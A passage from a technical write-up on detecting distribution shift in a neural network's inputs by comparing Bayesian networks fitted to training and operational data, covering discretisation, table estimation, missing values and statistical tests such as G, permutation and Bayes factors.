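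For a variable without parents, these results suggest using five to ten intervals. The designer can choose a number closer to five if shifts in the mean matter most, or closer to ten if changes in spread or shape do.

### Why finer intervals cost more in child tables

Finer intervals add rows to a child's table as well as entries to each row. Going from 5 intervals to 10 therefore raises the number of free probabilities from 500 to 9,000 for a feature with three parents, but only from 4 to 9 for a feature without parents.

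This is why child tables account for almost all of the free probabilities in the network with three layers of three features:

| Intervals per feature | Three features without parents | Six features with three parents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 6 × 125 × 4 = 3,000 | 3,012 |
| 10 | 3 × 9 = 27 | 6 × 1,000 × 9 = 54,000 | 54,027 |

The extra rows also leave less data for each row. A window of 10,000 inputs has an average of 80 inputs per row with 5 intervals, but only 10 per row with 10 intervals, and those 10 are spread over ten entries.

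The two outer intervals add many probabilities to the network for the same reason. Adding them to 5 ordinary intervals gives each feature 7 and raises the number of free probabilities about fourfold, to 12,366. Of the 343 rows in each child table, 218 involve a parent value outside the training range, so the training data contain no examples of them. The network stays smaller if the outer intervals are left out and out-of-range values are counted separately for each feature.

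Some evidence suggests that coarse intervals are enough to detect changes in the relationships between variables. In *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data*, Rolke (2026) applied chi-squared tests to pairs of variables, using grids from 2 × 2 to 20 × 20. In almost all cases, fewer intervals gave more power. When only the relationship changed and each variable kept the same distribution, a chi-squared test with few intervals often did much better than any other method. The looped rain sensor produces this kind of change. The study used grids only for two variables because the number of cells grows quickly as variables are added.

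A designer can also use different intervals for a feature in its own table and as a parent. For example, each feature could have 10 intervals in its own table, which the software merges into 3 when the feature is a parent. Each child table then has 27 rows instead of 1,000, and the whole network needs 1,485 free probabilities.

### How cutting distorts relationships

With wide parent intervals, a child's table can change even if the child depends on the parent exactly as before, because each row averages over all the parent values in an interval, and those values can move within it.

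Suppose a parent is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and is cut at 0. Its average value is 0.80 in the upper interval and −0.80 in the lower one. If its mean rises to 0.5, these averages rise to 1.01 and −0.64. A child that increases with its parent will therefore have higher values in both rows of its table, so the table changes although only the parent's distribution has shifted. This did not happen in the brightness example, because the probability of low contrast was the same throughout each interval.

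Finer intervals reduce the problem. With ten intervals holding equal shares of the data, the same shift raises the parent's average by about 0.003 in the intervals next to the median and by 0.10 in the top interval. Using more parent intervals therefore keeps more of a parent's shift out of its children's tables, but it also makes those tables larger.

Cutting can also create relationships that the graph leaves out. *A Multivariate Discretization Method for Learning Bayesian Networks from Mixed Data* (2013) warns that discretisation can generate spurious dependencies, especially when the designer cuts each variable without considering the others. Suppose three normally distributed features form a chain, one per layer, and each neighbouring pair has a correlation of 0.8. Given the exact value of the middle feature, the outer two are independent, so the graph needs no arrow between them. But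 if the network records only whether the middle feature is above its median, the outer two have a correlation of 0.39 among inputs with the same recorded value, so leaving out the arrow is now wrong. Checking the graph's independences on the training data, as described earlier, would find this error.

*A Multivariate Discretization Method* cuts each variable into intervals, taking into account its interactions with the others. In *Learning Discrete Bayesian Networks from Continuous Data*, Chen, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2015) propose a Bayesian method that can choose the cuts and the network's arrows together. They report that the choice of cuts significantly affects a network's accuracy, speed and interpretability. Their method's running time grows with the square of the problem's size, rather than with the cube as in other standard techniques.

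Both methods are designed to model one dataset well, not to detect a change between two. If a variable is unrelated to the others in the training data, they could reasonably leave it in one wide interval. The variable's probability table would then have a single entry of 1 and could never show a shift. A designer who uses such a method for monitoring should therefore set a minimum number of intervals for every variable.

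### Doing without intervals

A linear Gaussian network keeps the arrows but replaces each table with a regression. Each variable equals a constant, plus a coefficient times each of its parents, plus normally distributed noise:

X = b₀ + b₁ × parent₁ + … + bₚ × parentₚ + noise, where the noise has variance s²

Two models with the same arrows describe the same distribution if the constants, coefficients and noise variances all match. The comparison becomes a test of equal regressions, one for each variable. The software fits the regression to the N training inputs, to the n inputs in the window and to both together, and calculates the average squared residual each time. The likelihood-ratio statistic is

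(N + n) log s²(both) − N log s²(training) − n log s²(window)

If nothing has changed and the samples are large, the test statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with p + 2 degrees of freedom: one for the constant, p for the coefficients and one for the variance.

A feature without parents needs two numbers and a feature with three parents needs five, so the network with nine features needs 36 numbers instead of 3,012. The test also needs less data if the features are normally distributed. For a feature without parents, it needs about 965 values to detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in the mean, compared with 1,330 when using five equally filled intervals. To detect a 10% rise in the standard deviation, it needs about 500 values, compared with 1,500.

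But a linear Gaussian network can only reflect changes in means, straight-line relationships and variances. If one group of values splits into two while the mean and variance stay the same, the fitted model does not change. Curved relationships cause false attributions like those from wide intervals. Suppose a child equals the square of its parent plus noise. When the parent is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0. If the parent's mean moves to 0.5, the slope becomes 1, although the child still depends on the parent in the same way. Heavy-tailed noise also causes false alarms, because it makes estimated variances fluctuate more than the test assumes. Berthier and colleagues' density plots of hidden features are visibly irregular, so a designer should check these assumptions on the training data first.

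Kim, Liu and Kolar (2019), in *Two-sample inference for high-dimensional Markov networks*, offer a test that needs neither intervals nor normal distributions. A Markov network uses lines without direction instead of arrows, and two variables have no line between them if they are independent given all the others. The designer chooses a set of functions ψ of single variables and pairs, such as the product of two variables. Each distribution is then proportional to exp(γ · ψ(x)), where γ is a list of weights. Dividing one distribution by the other gives

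p_training(x) / p_use(x) = exp(θ · ψ(x)) / constant, where θ = γ_training − γ_use

The ratio depends on the two sets of weights only through their difference, θ. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate θ directly, without fitting either network. This works even if both networks have many lines, as long as only a few weights differ. Kim and colleagues then correct the estimate for bias and use resampling to test whether all the differences are zero.

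If the functions include every pair of variables, this test can detect changes in the relationship between variables that a Bayesian network leaves unconnected, such as rain that starts to fall mostly at night. However, its results are harder to trace to a cause. Suppose contrast equals a × weather + b × light + noise, with all three variables continuous and normally distributed. The weight for the pair of weather and light is then proportional to a × b, because both variables affect contrast. If a faulty rain sensor halves a, that weight halves too, and the test can indicate a changed link between weather and light even though they are still independent. In a linear Gaussian network with the original arrows, only the regression for contrast would change.

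## Estimating the two sets of probability tables

Once the designer has settled the variables, intervals and arrows, estimating the tables is mostly counting. But several ordinary choices can make the two models differ even when P(X) has not changed.

### The counts

Let N(u) be the number of inputs whose parents have configuration u, and N(x, u) the number of those in which the variable itself has value x. *Parameter Estimation*, a textbook chapter on Bayesian networks, gives the estimate as

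P(x | u) ≈ N(x, u) / N(u)

This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the one that makes the observed data most probable. The log-likelihood is the sum of N(x, u) × log P(x | u) over all table entries. Each row's probabilities appear only in that row's terms, so the software can estimate each row separately.

Suppose the driving system has 10,000 training images, 2,000 of them taken in wet weather, and a window of 1,000 images, 300 of them taken in wet weather. Night still makes up 30% of images in any weather, and contrast depends on weather and light as before. The estimate of P(wet) rises from 2,000/10,000 = 0.20 in training to 300/1,000 = 0.30 in the window. The expected counts for the contrast table are as follows.

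| Weather and light | Training: low contrast / images | Window: low contrast / images | P(low contrast), both | Standard deviation of window estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 280 / 5,600 | 24.5 / 490 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Dry night | 720 / 2,400 | 63 / 210 | 0.30 | 0.032 |
| Wet day | 280 / 1,400 | 42 / 210 | 0.20 | 0.028 |
| Wet night | 360 / 600 | 54 / 90 | 0.60 | 0.052 |

As in the earlier example of a rise in wet weather, the contrast table stays the same. Real counts would vary around the expected ones. The last column uses a formula from lecture slides by Gogate, in which the variance of an estimate is approximately p(1 − p) divided by the expected number of inputs in the row. A gap of 0.05 between the two models would be unremarkable for wet nights, but for dry days it would be nearly five standard deviations, even after allowing for error in the training estimate.

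### Pseudo-counts and empty rows

Small counts produce zeros. If a row has ten images and none has low contrast, the maximum-likelihood estimate makes low contrast impossible in that situation, which is a strong conclusion to draw from ten images. The usual remedy is a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over the possible contents of a row before any data arrive. In practice it adds a pseudo-count α(x, u) to each count:

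P(x | u) ≈ [N(x, u) + α(x, u)] / [N(u) + α(u)]

Here α(u) is the sum of the row's pseudo-counts. Heckerman calls the corresponding total for a single variable an equivalent sample size, because the prior has the same weight as that many real observations. A common choice is a pseudo-count of 1 for every entry.

Adding 1 to each count works well for estimating one model, but it can mislead when comparing two models based on different amounts of data. If the whole window comes from one night, it has no daytime images, and adding 1 to each count gives both daytime rows probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. The training estimate for the probability of low contrast on dry days is 281/5,602 = 0.05, so this probability seems to have risen tenfold, even though the window contains no evidence about daytime contrast.

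Rows with a little data have a milder version of the same problem. In the network with ten intervals per feature, a reference set of 20,000 images averages 20 images per row in the later tables, and a window of 10,000 averages 10. If one interval in such a row has a true probability of 0.9 in both periods, and each of the ten entries gets a pseudo-count of 1, the expected estimates are (18 + 1)/(20 + 10) = 0.63 and (9 + 1)/(10 + 10) = 0.50. The gap of 0.13 is not due to chance and would recur in every window of this size.

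One can instead centre the operational model's prior on the training model by setting each pseudo-count to a constant times the training probability. An empty row then repeats the training row, but the prior also pulls every sparse row towards the training values, so it can hide real shifts. For a test, it is better to use the raw counts and leave out rows that are empty in either dataset. The *bn.fit* function in the R package bnlearn has a suitable default. According to its manual, maximum-likelihood estimates for unobserved parent configurations are undefined, and the software substitutes equal probabilities only on request. The operator should also record how many rows are left out, since a comparison that covers a third of the table is much weaker evidence of stability than one that covers it all.

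### Why rows need different weights

The simplest summary of the difference between two tables is the average squared difference between their entries. This average gives a row estimated from five observations the same weight as a row estimated from five thousand.

Suppose a variable has two values, its table has two rows, and the training probabilities are known almost exactly. In the first row, the true probability rises from 0.05 to 0.07, and the window has 5,000 inputs for that row. In the second row, the true probability is 0.5 in both periods, and the window has only 5 inputs. The real change in the first row adds 0.02² = 0.0004 to the sum of squares. Sampling error in the second row adds 0.5 × 0.5/5 = 0.05 on average, which is 125 times as much.

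Dividing each squared difference by its variance when nothing has changed removes the problem:

N(u) × (difference)² / [p(1 − p)]

Every row's value is then expected to be about 1 when nothing has changed. The second row averages 1, while the real change alone adds 5,000 × 0.0004/0.0475 = 42 to the first row. The G-test weights rows in nearly the same way.

Alshareef and colleagues compared corresponding tables using plain mean squared error and describe no weighting by row. The unweighted error did little harm in the experiment described earlier, which moved one feature's values into neighbouring intervals, because both sets of tables came from the same inputs. With two independent samples, every table would differ, and the sparsest rows would usually differ most.

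### Which data to use as the reference

It is risky to estimate the training model's tables from the images that trained the neural network, although Berthier and colleagues note that most methods use those images to identify the hidden features. Training adjusts the network's weights to fit those images, so its activations on them may differ from its activations on new images from the same source. The hidden features would then have a different distribution in the first window, even if P(X) were unchanged.

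For example, suppose a feature near the output is high when the network strongly favours one answer. It might be high for 95% of the images the network trained on, but for only 85% of new ones. In a window of 1,000 images, this difference is about 14 times the standard deviation expected from chance, so every window would raise an alarm. The size of the effect depends on how closely the network has fitted its training images, and I expect it to be largest in the later layers.

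Held-out images avoid this problem because they come from the same source but were not used to train the network. Alshareef and colleagues fitted their Bayesian networks on 20,000 training images but measured shift by comparing 10,000 held-out images with altered copies of them. The network had trained on neither set, so overfitting could not explain the difference between them.

The designer can still use the training images to choose the feature formulas and cut points, then estimate the reference tables from held-out images. This also removes the extra uncertainty that arises when the same data determine both the cuts and the tables, but it leaves a smaller reference set and therefore noisier tables. Before deployment, the designer can check the false-alarm rate by repeatedly splitting the held-out images at random into two parts and comparing them. With a threshold of 0.05, about 5% of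 these comparisons should raise an alarm.

Measured attributes such as rain don't have this overfitting problem, because their values don't depend on whether a network has trained on the image. But designers often rebalance training data. If they doubled the share of wet images to improve performance in rain, a table estimated from the rebalanced set would differ from ordinary driving on the first day. That difference between training and use is real, but it would keep the alarm on permanently and so mask any later change. An operator who wants to know whether conditions have changed since the system passed its acceptance tests should instead estimate the reference tables from data collected during those tests.

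### Values never seen in training

A value that never appears in the training data may still be possible. If none of 10,000 training images shows snow, the true probability of snow could be as high as 0.0003, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, a window of 1,000 images would contain at least one snowy image 26% of the time, so one snowy image is weak evidence of shift. Five would be strong evidence, because the chance of seeing five or more is below one in 50,000.

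Berthier and colleagues also use the training model to check individual inputs, and treat any input with a probability of zero as an outlier. Ordinary new images can fail this check, although the images used to fit the tables cannot. With ten intervals per feature and 20,000 images, each later table has two images per entry on average. If the images were spread evenly, about 14% of the entries would be empty by chance, and more than half of new images would fall in an empty entry of at least one of the six later tables. The share of new images affected is lower in practice because real features are less evenly spread. Pseudo-counts help with this check because they replace the zeros with small probabilities, even though they are harmful when comparing tables.

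A new parent value also creates rows with no counterpart in the training model. If snow appears, the weather table can show the change, but the training model has no estimate of contrast in snow to compare with the new one.

### Missing values

Dropping every incomplete input can distort the tables. *Parameter Estimation* gives an example with 20 cases, half with A = a₁ and half with A = a₂. If five of the a₂ cases lack a value for another variable, B, dropping them raises the estimate of P(a₁) from 1/2 to 2/3. bnlearn's *Parameter learning from data with missing values* illustrates a better method, which estimates each variable's table from the inputs that have values for that variable and its parents. In the example, this method uses all 20 cases to estimate the table for A.

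Whether this is enough depends on why the values are missing. If a rain sensor fails at random moments (missing completely at random), the remaining readings are representative. If it fails more often at night (missing at random), the readings are still representative among images with the same light. But if heavy rain makes it fail (nonignorable missingness), the remaining readings will understate P(wet), and the data alone cannot correct this.

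When values are missing at random, the expectation-maximisation algorithm (EM) can also use the incomplete inputs. It starts with a guess at the tables and repeats two steps:

1. **Expectation.** Use the current tables to calculate the probability of each possible missing value, and add these probabilities to the counts as fractions.
2. **Maximisation.** Treat the results as ordinary counts and re-estimate the tables.

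For example, a low-contrast night image may have no weather reading. With the training tables as the starting guess, the probability that the night was wet is 0.20 × 0.60/(0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 1/3. The image adds 1/3 to the count of low-contrast wet nights and 2/3 to the count of low-contrast dry nights. The software updates the operational tables from these counts, recalculates the fractions with the updated tables, and repeats both steps until the tables stop changing. Calculating the fractions from the training tables every time would pull the operational model towards the training model and hide part of a shift.

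Fractional counts also contain less information than real ones. If half the images in a row have no contrast reading, EM fills in the gaps at the rate found in the other half. This doubles the row's total count without making the estimate more accurate. If the training set is large and complete, a test that treats all of the row's counts as real observations would raise false alarms about 17% of the time instead of 5%.

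A change in how often values are missing can look like a change in the values themselves. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a healthcare provider's records of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19, which listed only 40.5% as vaccinated. Between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose, many of them probably elsewhere. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump even though the patients were the same.

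This happens because the records use one value for both "not vaccinated" and "unknown". The driving system would have the same problem if it recorded "dry" whenever the rain sensor failed. If the sensor failed at random for a quarter of images, the recorded rate of wet weather would fall from 0.20 to 0.15, and the rate of low contrast on "dry" days would rise from 0.05 to 0.059. Adding a "no reading" value to the weather variable would separate sensor failures from real changes in the weather. The probability of "no reading" would rise from 0 to 0.25, while wet weather would still make up 20% of the actual readings.

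Recording which values are missing also matters for the predictive model. Zhou and colleagues prove that when the model's inputs include this record, a change in missingness is a form of covariate shift, provided that missingness is random or depends only on inputs that are always recorded. Without the record, P(Y | X) can change as well.

### Separate windows or a running update

The operator can estimate a new operational model from each window, or keep one model and update it with every input. A running update needs to drop old data or give it less weight. Otherwise, a model that began with the 10,000 training images and added the 1,000 new ones would estimate P(wet) as 2,300/11,000 = 0.209, which hides most of the rise to 0.30.

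*Parameter Estimation* describes a method called fading, which multiplies the old counts by a factor q slightly below 1 before adding each new case. The total count then settles at 1/(1 − q), the effective sample size, which is 1,000 for q = 0.999. If P(wet) jumped from 0.20 to 0.30, the estimate would take about 690 images to reach 0.25.

In the chapter's version, a row fades only when its parent configuration occurs. This suits a model that needs good estimates for rare situations, but is awkward for monitoring. Wet nights make up 6% of training images, so with an effective sample size of 1,000, a row for wet nights would reflect roughly the last 17,000 images, while the weather table would reflect the last 1,000. Fading every row after every image keeps all the tables on the same period, but leaves only about 60 images' worth of counts for wet nights.

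Faded counts also complicate testing. Because recent images have more weight than older ones, the variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)(1 − q)/(1 + q). With q = 0.999, this is the variance of about 2,000 equally weighted images, so a test that used the total count of 1,000 would be too cautious. But checking the tables after every image makes a false alarm more likely over time, and successive checks share nearly all their data. Separate windows avoid both complications, so they are better for formal tests. A running update is still useful for plotting how the tables change between tests.

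Separate windows must each contain a representative sample of normal use. A window from a single night would raise an alarm about light, because P(night) would be 1 instead of 0.30. The operator can avoid this by making each window cover whole days, or by comparing it with reference images from the same hours. Seasonal changes need similar treatment if the operator regards them as normal.

Neighbouring video frames are another problem because they are nearly identical. If a window of 1,000 frames consists of 100 scenes with ten such frames each, the standard deviation of the estimated P(wet) is about 0.04, compared with 0.013 for 1,000 independent images. Taking one frame from each scene reduces the counts but makes the test valid.

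## Testing whether the two models differ

Berthier and colleagues don't name a test for comparing the two sets of tables, so the operator has to choose one. A likelihood-ratio test is the natural starting point, because it uses the same likelihood that the estimated tables maximise.

### The likelihood-ratio test

The test compares two explanations of the data. Under the null hypothesis, one set of tables produced both the training data and the window, so the best estimate of those tables pools the counts. Under the alternative, each dataset has its own tables. Separate tables always fit at least as well as pooled ones, since they are free to be equal. The test statistic, G, measures how much better they fit:

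G = 2 × [log-likelihood with separate tables − log-likelihood with pooled tables]

Let N(x, u) again be the training counts, and let n(x, u) be the window counts. Because the log-likelihood splits by row, the row for parent configuration u contributes

G(u) = 2 Σₓ [N(x, u) log (P_train(x | u) / P_pooled(x | u)) + n(x, u) log (P_use(x | u) / P_pooled(x | u))]

This is an ordinary G-test of whether the training and window counts in that row come from the same distribution. Summing G over the rows gives G for one variable's table, and summing over the variables gives G for the network.

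Separate tables have twice as many free probabilities as pooled tables, so the degrees of freedom equal the number of free probabilities in a single network. That is 6 for the driving network and 3,012 for the network with three layers of three features and five intervals each. If nothing has changed and the counts are large, G follows a chi-squared distribution with that many degrees of freedom. A test at the 5% level raises an alarm when G exceeds 12.6 for the driving network, or about 3,141 for the larger one. For each row the operator leaves out because it is empty in one dataset, the degrees of freedom fall by k − 1, where k is the number of values the variable can take.

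The same test can be run as a test of conditional independence. The operator puts the training data and the window in one file, adds a column recording which dataset each input came from, and tests whether a variable is independent of that column given its parents. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) detect changes this way in *Why did the distribution change?*, using a kernel-based test because they do not assume a particular form for the relationships. For variables with few values, a test on the counts is enough. Scutari's lecture slides *Further Statistical Methods* (2015) give its degrees of freedom as (R − 1)(C − 1)L, where R is the number of datasets, C is the number of values and L is the number of rows in the variable's probability table. With two datasets this is (C − 1)L, as above. The R package bnlearn already includes this test, so the operator does not have to write one.

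### Pearson's chi-squared and a worked example

Pearson's chi-squared statistic is a close substitute for G. It sums (observed − expected)²/expected over the same counts, with expected counts calculated from the pooled tables, and has the same degrees of freedom. Scutari notes that the difference between the two statistics vanishes as the samples grow, and that Pearson's approaches the chi-squared distribution faster.

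In the earlier example, 2,000 of 10,000 training images and 300 of 1,000 window images show wet weather. The pooled estimate is 2,300/11,000 = 0.209, so the expected number of wet images in the window is 209. For a variable with two values, Pearson's statistic simplifies to

0.10² / [0.209 × 0.791 × (1/10,000 + 1/1,000)] = 55.0

G is 50.7. Both far exceed 3.84, the 5% threshold for one degree of freedom. If the rate of wet weather had stayed the same, a G this large would occur about once in a trillion windows.

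The next table extends the calculation to the whole network. The training counts match the training probabilities exactly. The window counts are invented, with ordinary sampling variation in everything except weather.

| Row | Training | Window | G | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet weather | 2,000 / 10,000 | 300 / 1,000 | 50.72 | 54.97 |
| Night | 3,000 / 10,000 | 312 / 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
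| Low contrast, dry day | 280 / 5,600 | 27 / 479 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Low contrast, dry night | 720 / 2,400 | 61 / 221 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Low contrast, wet day | 280 / 1,400 | 47 / 209 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Low contrast, wet night | 360 / 600 | 52 / 91 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Whole network | | | 53.21 | 57.49 |

The four contrast rows have a total G of 1.87 on four degrees of freedom (p = 0.76). The whole network has a G of 53.2 on six, so the overall test detects a difference, and the separate results suggest that it comes from weather.

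Adding the contributions from all the tables into G works well here because the network is small. In a larger network with 3,012 degrees of freedom, G has a standard deviation of about 78 when nothing has changed. A change that added 50 to G would usually go unnoticed, even if all 50 came from one table with a single free probability, so it is worth also testing each variable separately, with a correction for the number of tests.

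### The divergence between the two networks

G depends on how much data there is as well as on how far apart the distributions are. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures only the second:

D(P_use ‖ P_train) = Σₓ P_use(x) log [P_use(x) / P_train(x)]

The sum runs over every combination of values, which would be nearly two million terms for nine features with five intervals each. But when both networks have the same structure, each joint probability is a product of table entries with matching parents. The logarithm of the ratio is then a sum with one term per variable. Averaging each term over the operational distribution gives

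D(P_use ‖ P_train) = Σᵢ Σᵤ P_use(u) Σₓ P_use(x | u) log [P_use(x | u) / P_train(x | u)]

where i runs over the variables, u over the rows of that variable's table and x over its values. The divergence between the networks is therefore the sum of the divergences between corresponding rows, each weighted by how often its parent configuration occurs in use.

Budhathoki and colleagues use this decomposition to assign each variable a share of the total change. They choose this direction of the divergence because it is more natural to judge new data against an old model than the reverse. They acknowledge the drawback that a variable's share depends on how often its parents take each value, not only on its own table.

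The simple sum fails when the two networks have different structures. *Entropy and the Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Bayesian Networks* (2023) explains that the software must then use the whole of one network to compute the joint distribution of each variable and its parents in the other. Keeping the structure fixed avoids this computation, which can grow exponentially with the size of the groups of variables involved.

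The looped rain sensor is an example of how the weights work. Its readings don't change the weather or light tables, so all of the divergence comes from contrast.

| Recorded weather and light | P(low contrast), training → use | Divergence of the row | Share of images | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.56 | 0.0045 |
| Dry night | 0.30 → 0.36 | 0.008 | 0.24 | 0.0020 |
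| Wet day | 0.20 → 0.08 | 0.055 | 0.14 | 0.0077 |
| Wet night | 0.60 → 0.36 | 0.117 | 0.06 | 0.0070 |
| Total | | | | 0.0213 |

The row for wet nights changes most. Its divergence is more than twice that of the row for wet days, but it contributes slightly less to the total because wet nights are rarer.

### How the divergence relates to G

If the training probabilities were known exactly, G would equal 2n times the divergence calculated from the window's estimated tables, where n is the number of inputs in the window. For the rise in wet weather from 0.20 to 0.30, the divergence is 0.0282, and 2 × 1,000 × 0.0282 = 56.3. The actual G of 50.7 is lower because it also allows for error in the training estimate.

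This relationship also shows why an estimated divergence means little without the sample sizes. When nothing has changed, its average is not zero but about

½ × degrees of freedom × (1/N + 1/n)

where N is the number of training inputs. For weather, with N = 10,000 and n = 1,000, this is 0.00055, so 0.0282 is about fifty times what chance would produce. In a window of only 20 images, six wet ones would give the same divergence of 0.0282, but the average due to chance would be 0.025. Budhathoki and colleagues warn of the same problem: comparing estimated tables directly assigns some of the change to variables that have not changed.

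The divergence also becomes infinite if the window contains a value that the training data lack, because the formula then divides by zero. *Square Hellinger Subadditivity for Bayesian Networks and its Applications to Identity Testing* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2016) points out that no finite sample is enough to test fit under this divergence unless very rare values can be ruled out. G remains finite because the pooled tables give every observed value a positive probability.

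### Permutation and bootstrap p-values

Even a finite G can be misleading when counts are small. Suppose the window of 1,000 images has one snowy image and the 10,000 training images have none. If we classify images only as snowy or not snowy, Pearson's statistic is 10.0 and G is 4.8. Their p-values under the chi-squared distribution are 0.002 and 0.03, so both would raise an alarm. But if nothing has changed, the one snowy image is equally likely to be any of the 11,000, so the chance that it falls in the window is 1/11, or 0.09.

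A permutation test gets this right, because it builds the null distribution from the data:

1. Calculate the test statistic from the real datasets.
2. Combine all the inputs, shuffle the labels that mark each one as training or window, and recalculate the statistic. The sizes of the two datasets stay the same.
3. Repeat the shuffle B times. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the real one)/(B + 1).

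*A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula and proves that the false alarm rate is at most the chosen threshold. The smallest possible p-value with B shuffles is 1/(B + 1), so reaching 0.001 takes at least 999 shuffles.

Shuffling whole images tests whether P(X) as a whole has changed. To test only the contrast table, the software should shuffle labels among images with the same weather and light. This keeps each row's totals fixed, so a change in how often it rains does not affect the test of contrast. Scutari describes this procedure for conditional tests in general.

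Shuffling whole images also keeps the false-alarm rate correct when hidden features are related in ways the graph leaves out. The chi-squared distribution for the network's total G assumes that different variables' contributions vary independently, which can fail if the graph omits a relationship. In the extreme case where two first-layer features are copies of each other, their G statistics are always equal, and a test on their sum using the 5% threshold for two degrees of freedom raises a false alarm about 8% of the time. Shuffling whole images moves both features together, which corrects this error. For the same reason, the software should shuffle whole scenes if the data consist of video scenes.

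Permutation is slow because the tables must be re-estimated for each shuffle. Scutari describes a compromise that uses a chi-squared distribution but sets its degrees of freedom to the average G over the shuffles. This typically takes a tenth as many shuffles, because an average is easier to estimate than the far tail of a distribution. It also adjusts automatically for empty table entries, which are very hard to allow for by hand. When the counts are large, all three methods give similar p-values. In Scutari's example, which tests for a relationship between two variables in records of 409 lizards, the p-value is 0.363 from the standard chi-squared distribution, 0.367 from permutation and 0.358 from the compromise.

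A parametric bootstrap simulates new data instead of shuffling the original data. It draws many pairs of datasets from the pooled network, with the same sizes as the real ones, and calculates G for each pair. This needs only the training counts, so it can be used when the operator cannot keep the original images. But the simulated data satisfy every independence assumption in the graph, so the bootstrap would not correct the false-alarm rate for the two copied features. Permutation is preferable when the original data are available.

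### Bayes factors

A large p-value may only mean there was too little data to detect a difference, so it does not show that the tables are the same. A Bayes factor can support either the conclusion that the tables are the same or the conclusion that they differ. It is the probability of the observed counts if the two datasets have separate tables, divided by the probability of those counts if the datasets share one table.

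Neither hypothesis specifies the table entries, so the calculation averages over all possible entries, weighted by a prior. With a Dirichlet prior, this average has an exact formula. For a row with counts c(x), total count c and pseudo-counts α(x) that add up to α, it is

M(c) = [Γ(α) / Γ(α + c)] × ∏ₓ [Γ(α(x) + c(x)) / Γ(α(x))]

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial for which Γ(m + 1) = m!. The Bayes factor for the row is

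M(training counts) × M(window counts) / M(pooled counts)

With a pseudo-count of 1 for each value, the Bayes factor for weather is about 4 billion in favour of separate tables. For light, with 3,000 nights in 10,000 and 312 in 1,000, the Bayes factor is 0.052, or about 19 to 1 in favour of a shared table. The corresponding p-value of 0.43 does not measure this support for no change.

Pseudo-counts cause trouble in a direct comparison of estimates, but not in the Bayes factor. If the window has no images for a row, M(window counts) is 1 and the pooled counts equal the training counts. The Bayes factor is then exactly 1, which means no evidence either way.

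Sverchkov and Cooper developed this comparison for Bayesian networks in *A Bayesian Approach for Identifying Multivariate Differences Between Groups* (2015). To turn Bayes factors into probabilities, they start with a prior probability that nothing has changed, which they can divide equally among the rows. If the probability that all six rows of the driving network are unchanged is 0.5, the probability for each row is 0.5^(1/6) = 0.89. The probability that the light table has changed then falls from 11% before the data to 0.6% after. To get the odds that at least one row of a table has changed, they add 1 to each row's posterior odds of a change, multiply the results and subtract 1, so one strongly changed row can flag a table whose other rows are stable.

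Sverchkov and Cooper tested the method on simulated data from networks fitted to four public datasets. In each pair of simulated datasets, one came from the original network and the other from an altered copy. The alterations either shuffled the probabilities in some rows or added or removed arrows. The task was to identify the altered variables. The Bayesian odds had a higher AUC than a regression method in 53 of 72 experimental settings. Their AUC was statistically significantly higher in 21 settings and significantly lower in 8.

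All eight of those losses involved changed arrows. The regression method was given the correct order of the variables, but the Bayesian method had to learn its networks without it. When both had the order, the Bayesian odds were significantly better in 43 settings and significantly worse in one. These results are encouraging, but they do not directly measure how well the method works with a frozen structure, because the software learned separate structures for each dataset and for the combined data.

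The main weakness of a Bayes factor is that it depends on the prior. Suppose 227 of the 1,000 window images show wet weather. G is then 4.0 and the p-value is 0.046, which would raise an alarm at the 5% level, but the Bayes factor favours a shared table by almost 4 to 1. This is because pseudo-counts of 1 make every rate of wet weather from 0 to 1 equally likely after a change, so a new rate this close to the old one would be unlikely. An operator who expects changes to be small should use a prior that gives small changes more weight, for example by centring the window's prior on the training probabilities.

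### Distances between tables

With enough data, a test can detect changes too small to matter. Suppose the training rate of wet weather is known almost exactly and a window of 100,000 images shows a rise from 0.200 to 0.203. The chi-squared statistic is 5.6, enough for an alarm, although only three more images in every thousand are wet. Reporting the size of a change alongside its p-value is therefore useful. The Kullback-Leibler divergence can measure that size, but it can become infinite when a new value appears, while several other distances stay finite.

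The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions is

H² = 1 − Σₓ √(P_train(x) × P_use(x))

The squared Hellinger distance H² between two distributions is 0 when they are equal and 1 when no outcome is possible under both. Daskalakis and Pan prove that, for two Bayesian networks with the same graph, H² is at most the sum of a local distance for each variable. This local distance compares the joint distributions of the variable and its parents, not just the rows of the variable's conditional probability table.

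The difference matters when the operator wants to find the cause of a shift. If P(wet) rises from 0.20 to 0.30 and nothing else changes, H² for the whole network is 0.0067. The local distance for weather is also 0.0067, and so is the one for contrast, because weather is one of its parents. The sum is therefore twice the true value, and half of it comes from contrast, whose table has not changed. The Kullback-Leibler decomposition avoids this double counting.

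The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of the Kullback-Leibler divergences of each distribution from the average of the two. For the same change in weather, it is also 0.0067. When a row has the same number of inputs, m, in both datasets, its G statistic is exactly 4m times the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two estimated rows. But this divergence generally can't be written as a sum over a network's variables, because the average of two networks' distributions may not satisfy the independences in their graph.

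For mean squared error, weighting each row by how often it occurs gives a direct link to the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For networks of two-valued variables with the same graph, Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2016), in *Testing Bayesian Networks*, prove that

2 Σ P_use(u) (p′ − p)² ≤ D(P_use ‖ P_train) ≤ Σ P_use(u) (p′ − p)² / [p(1 − p)]

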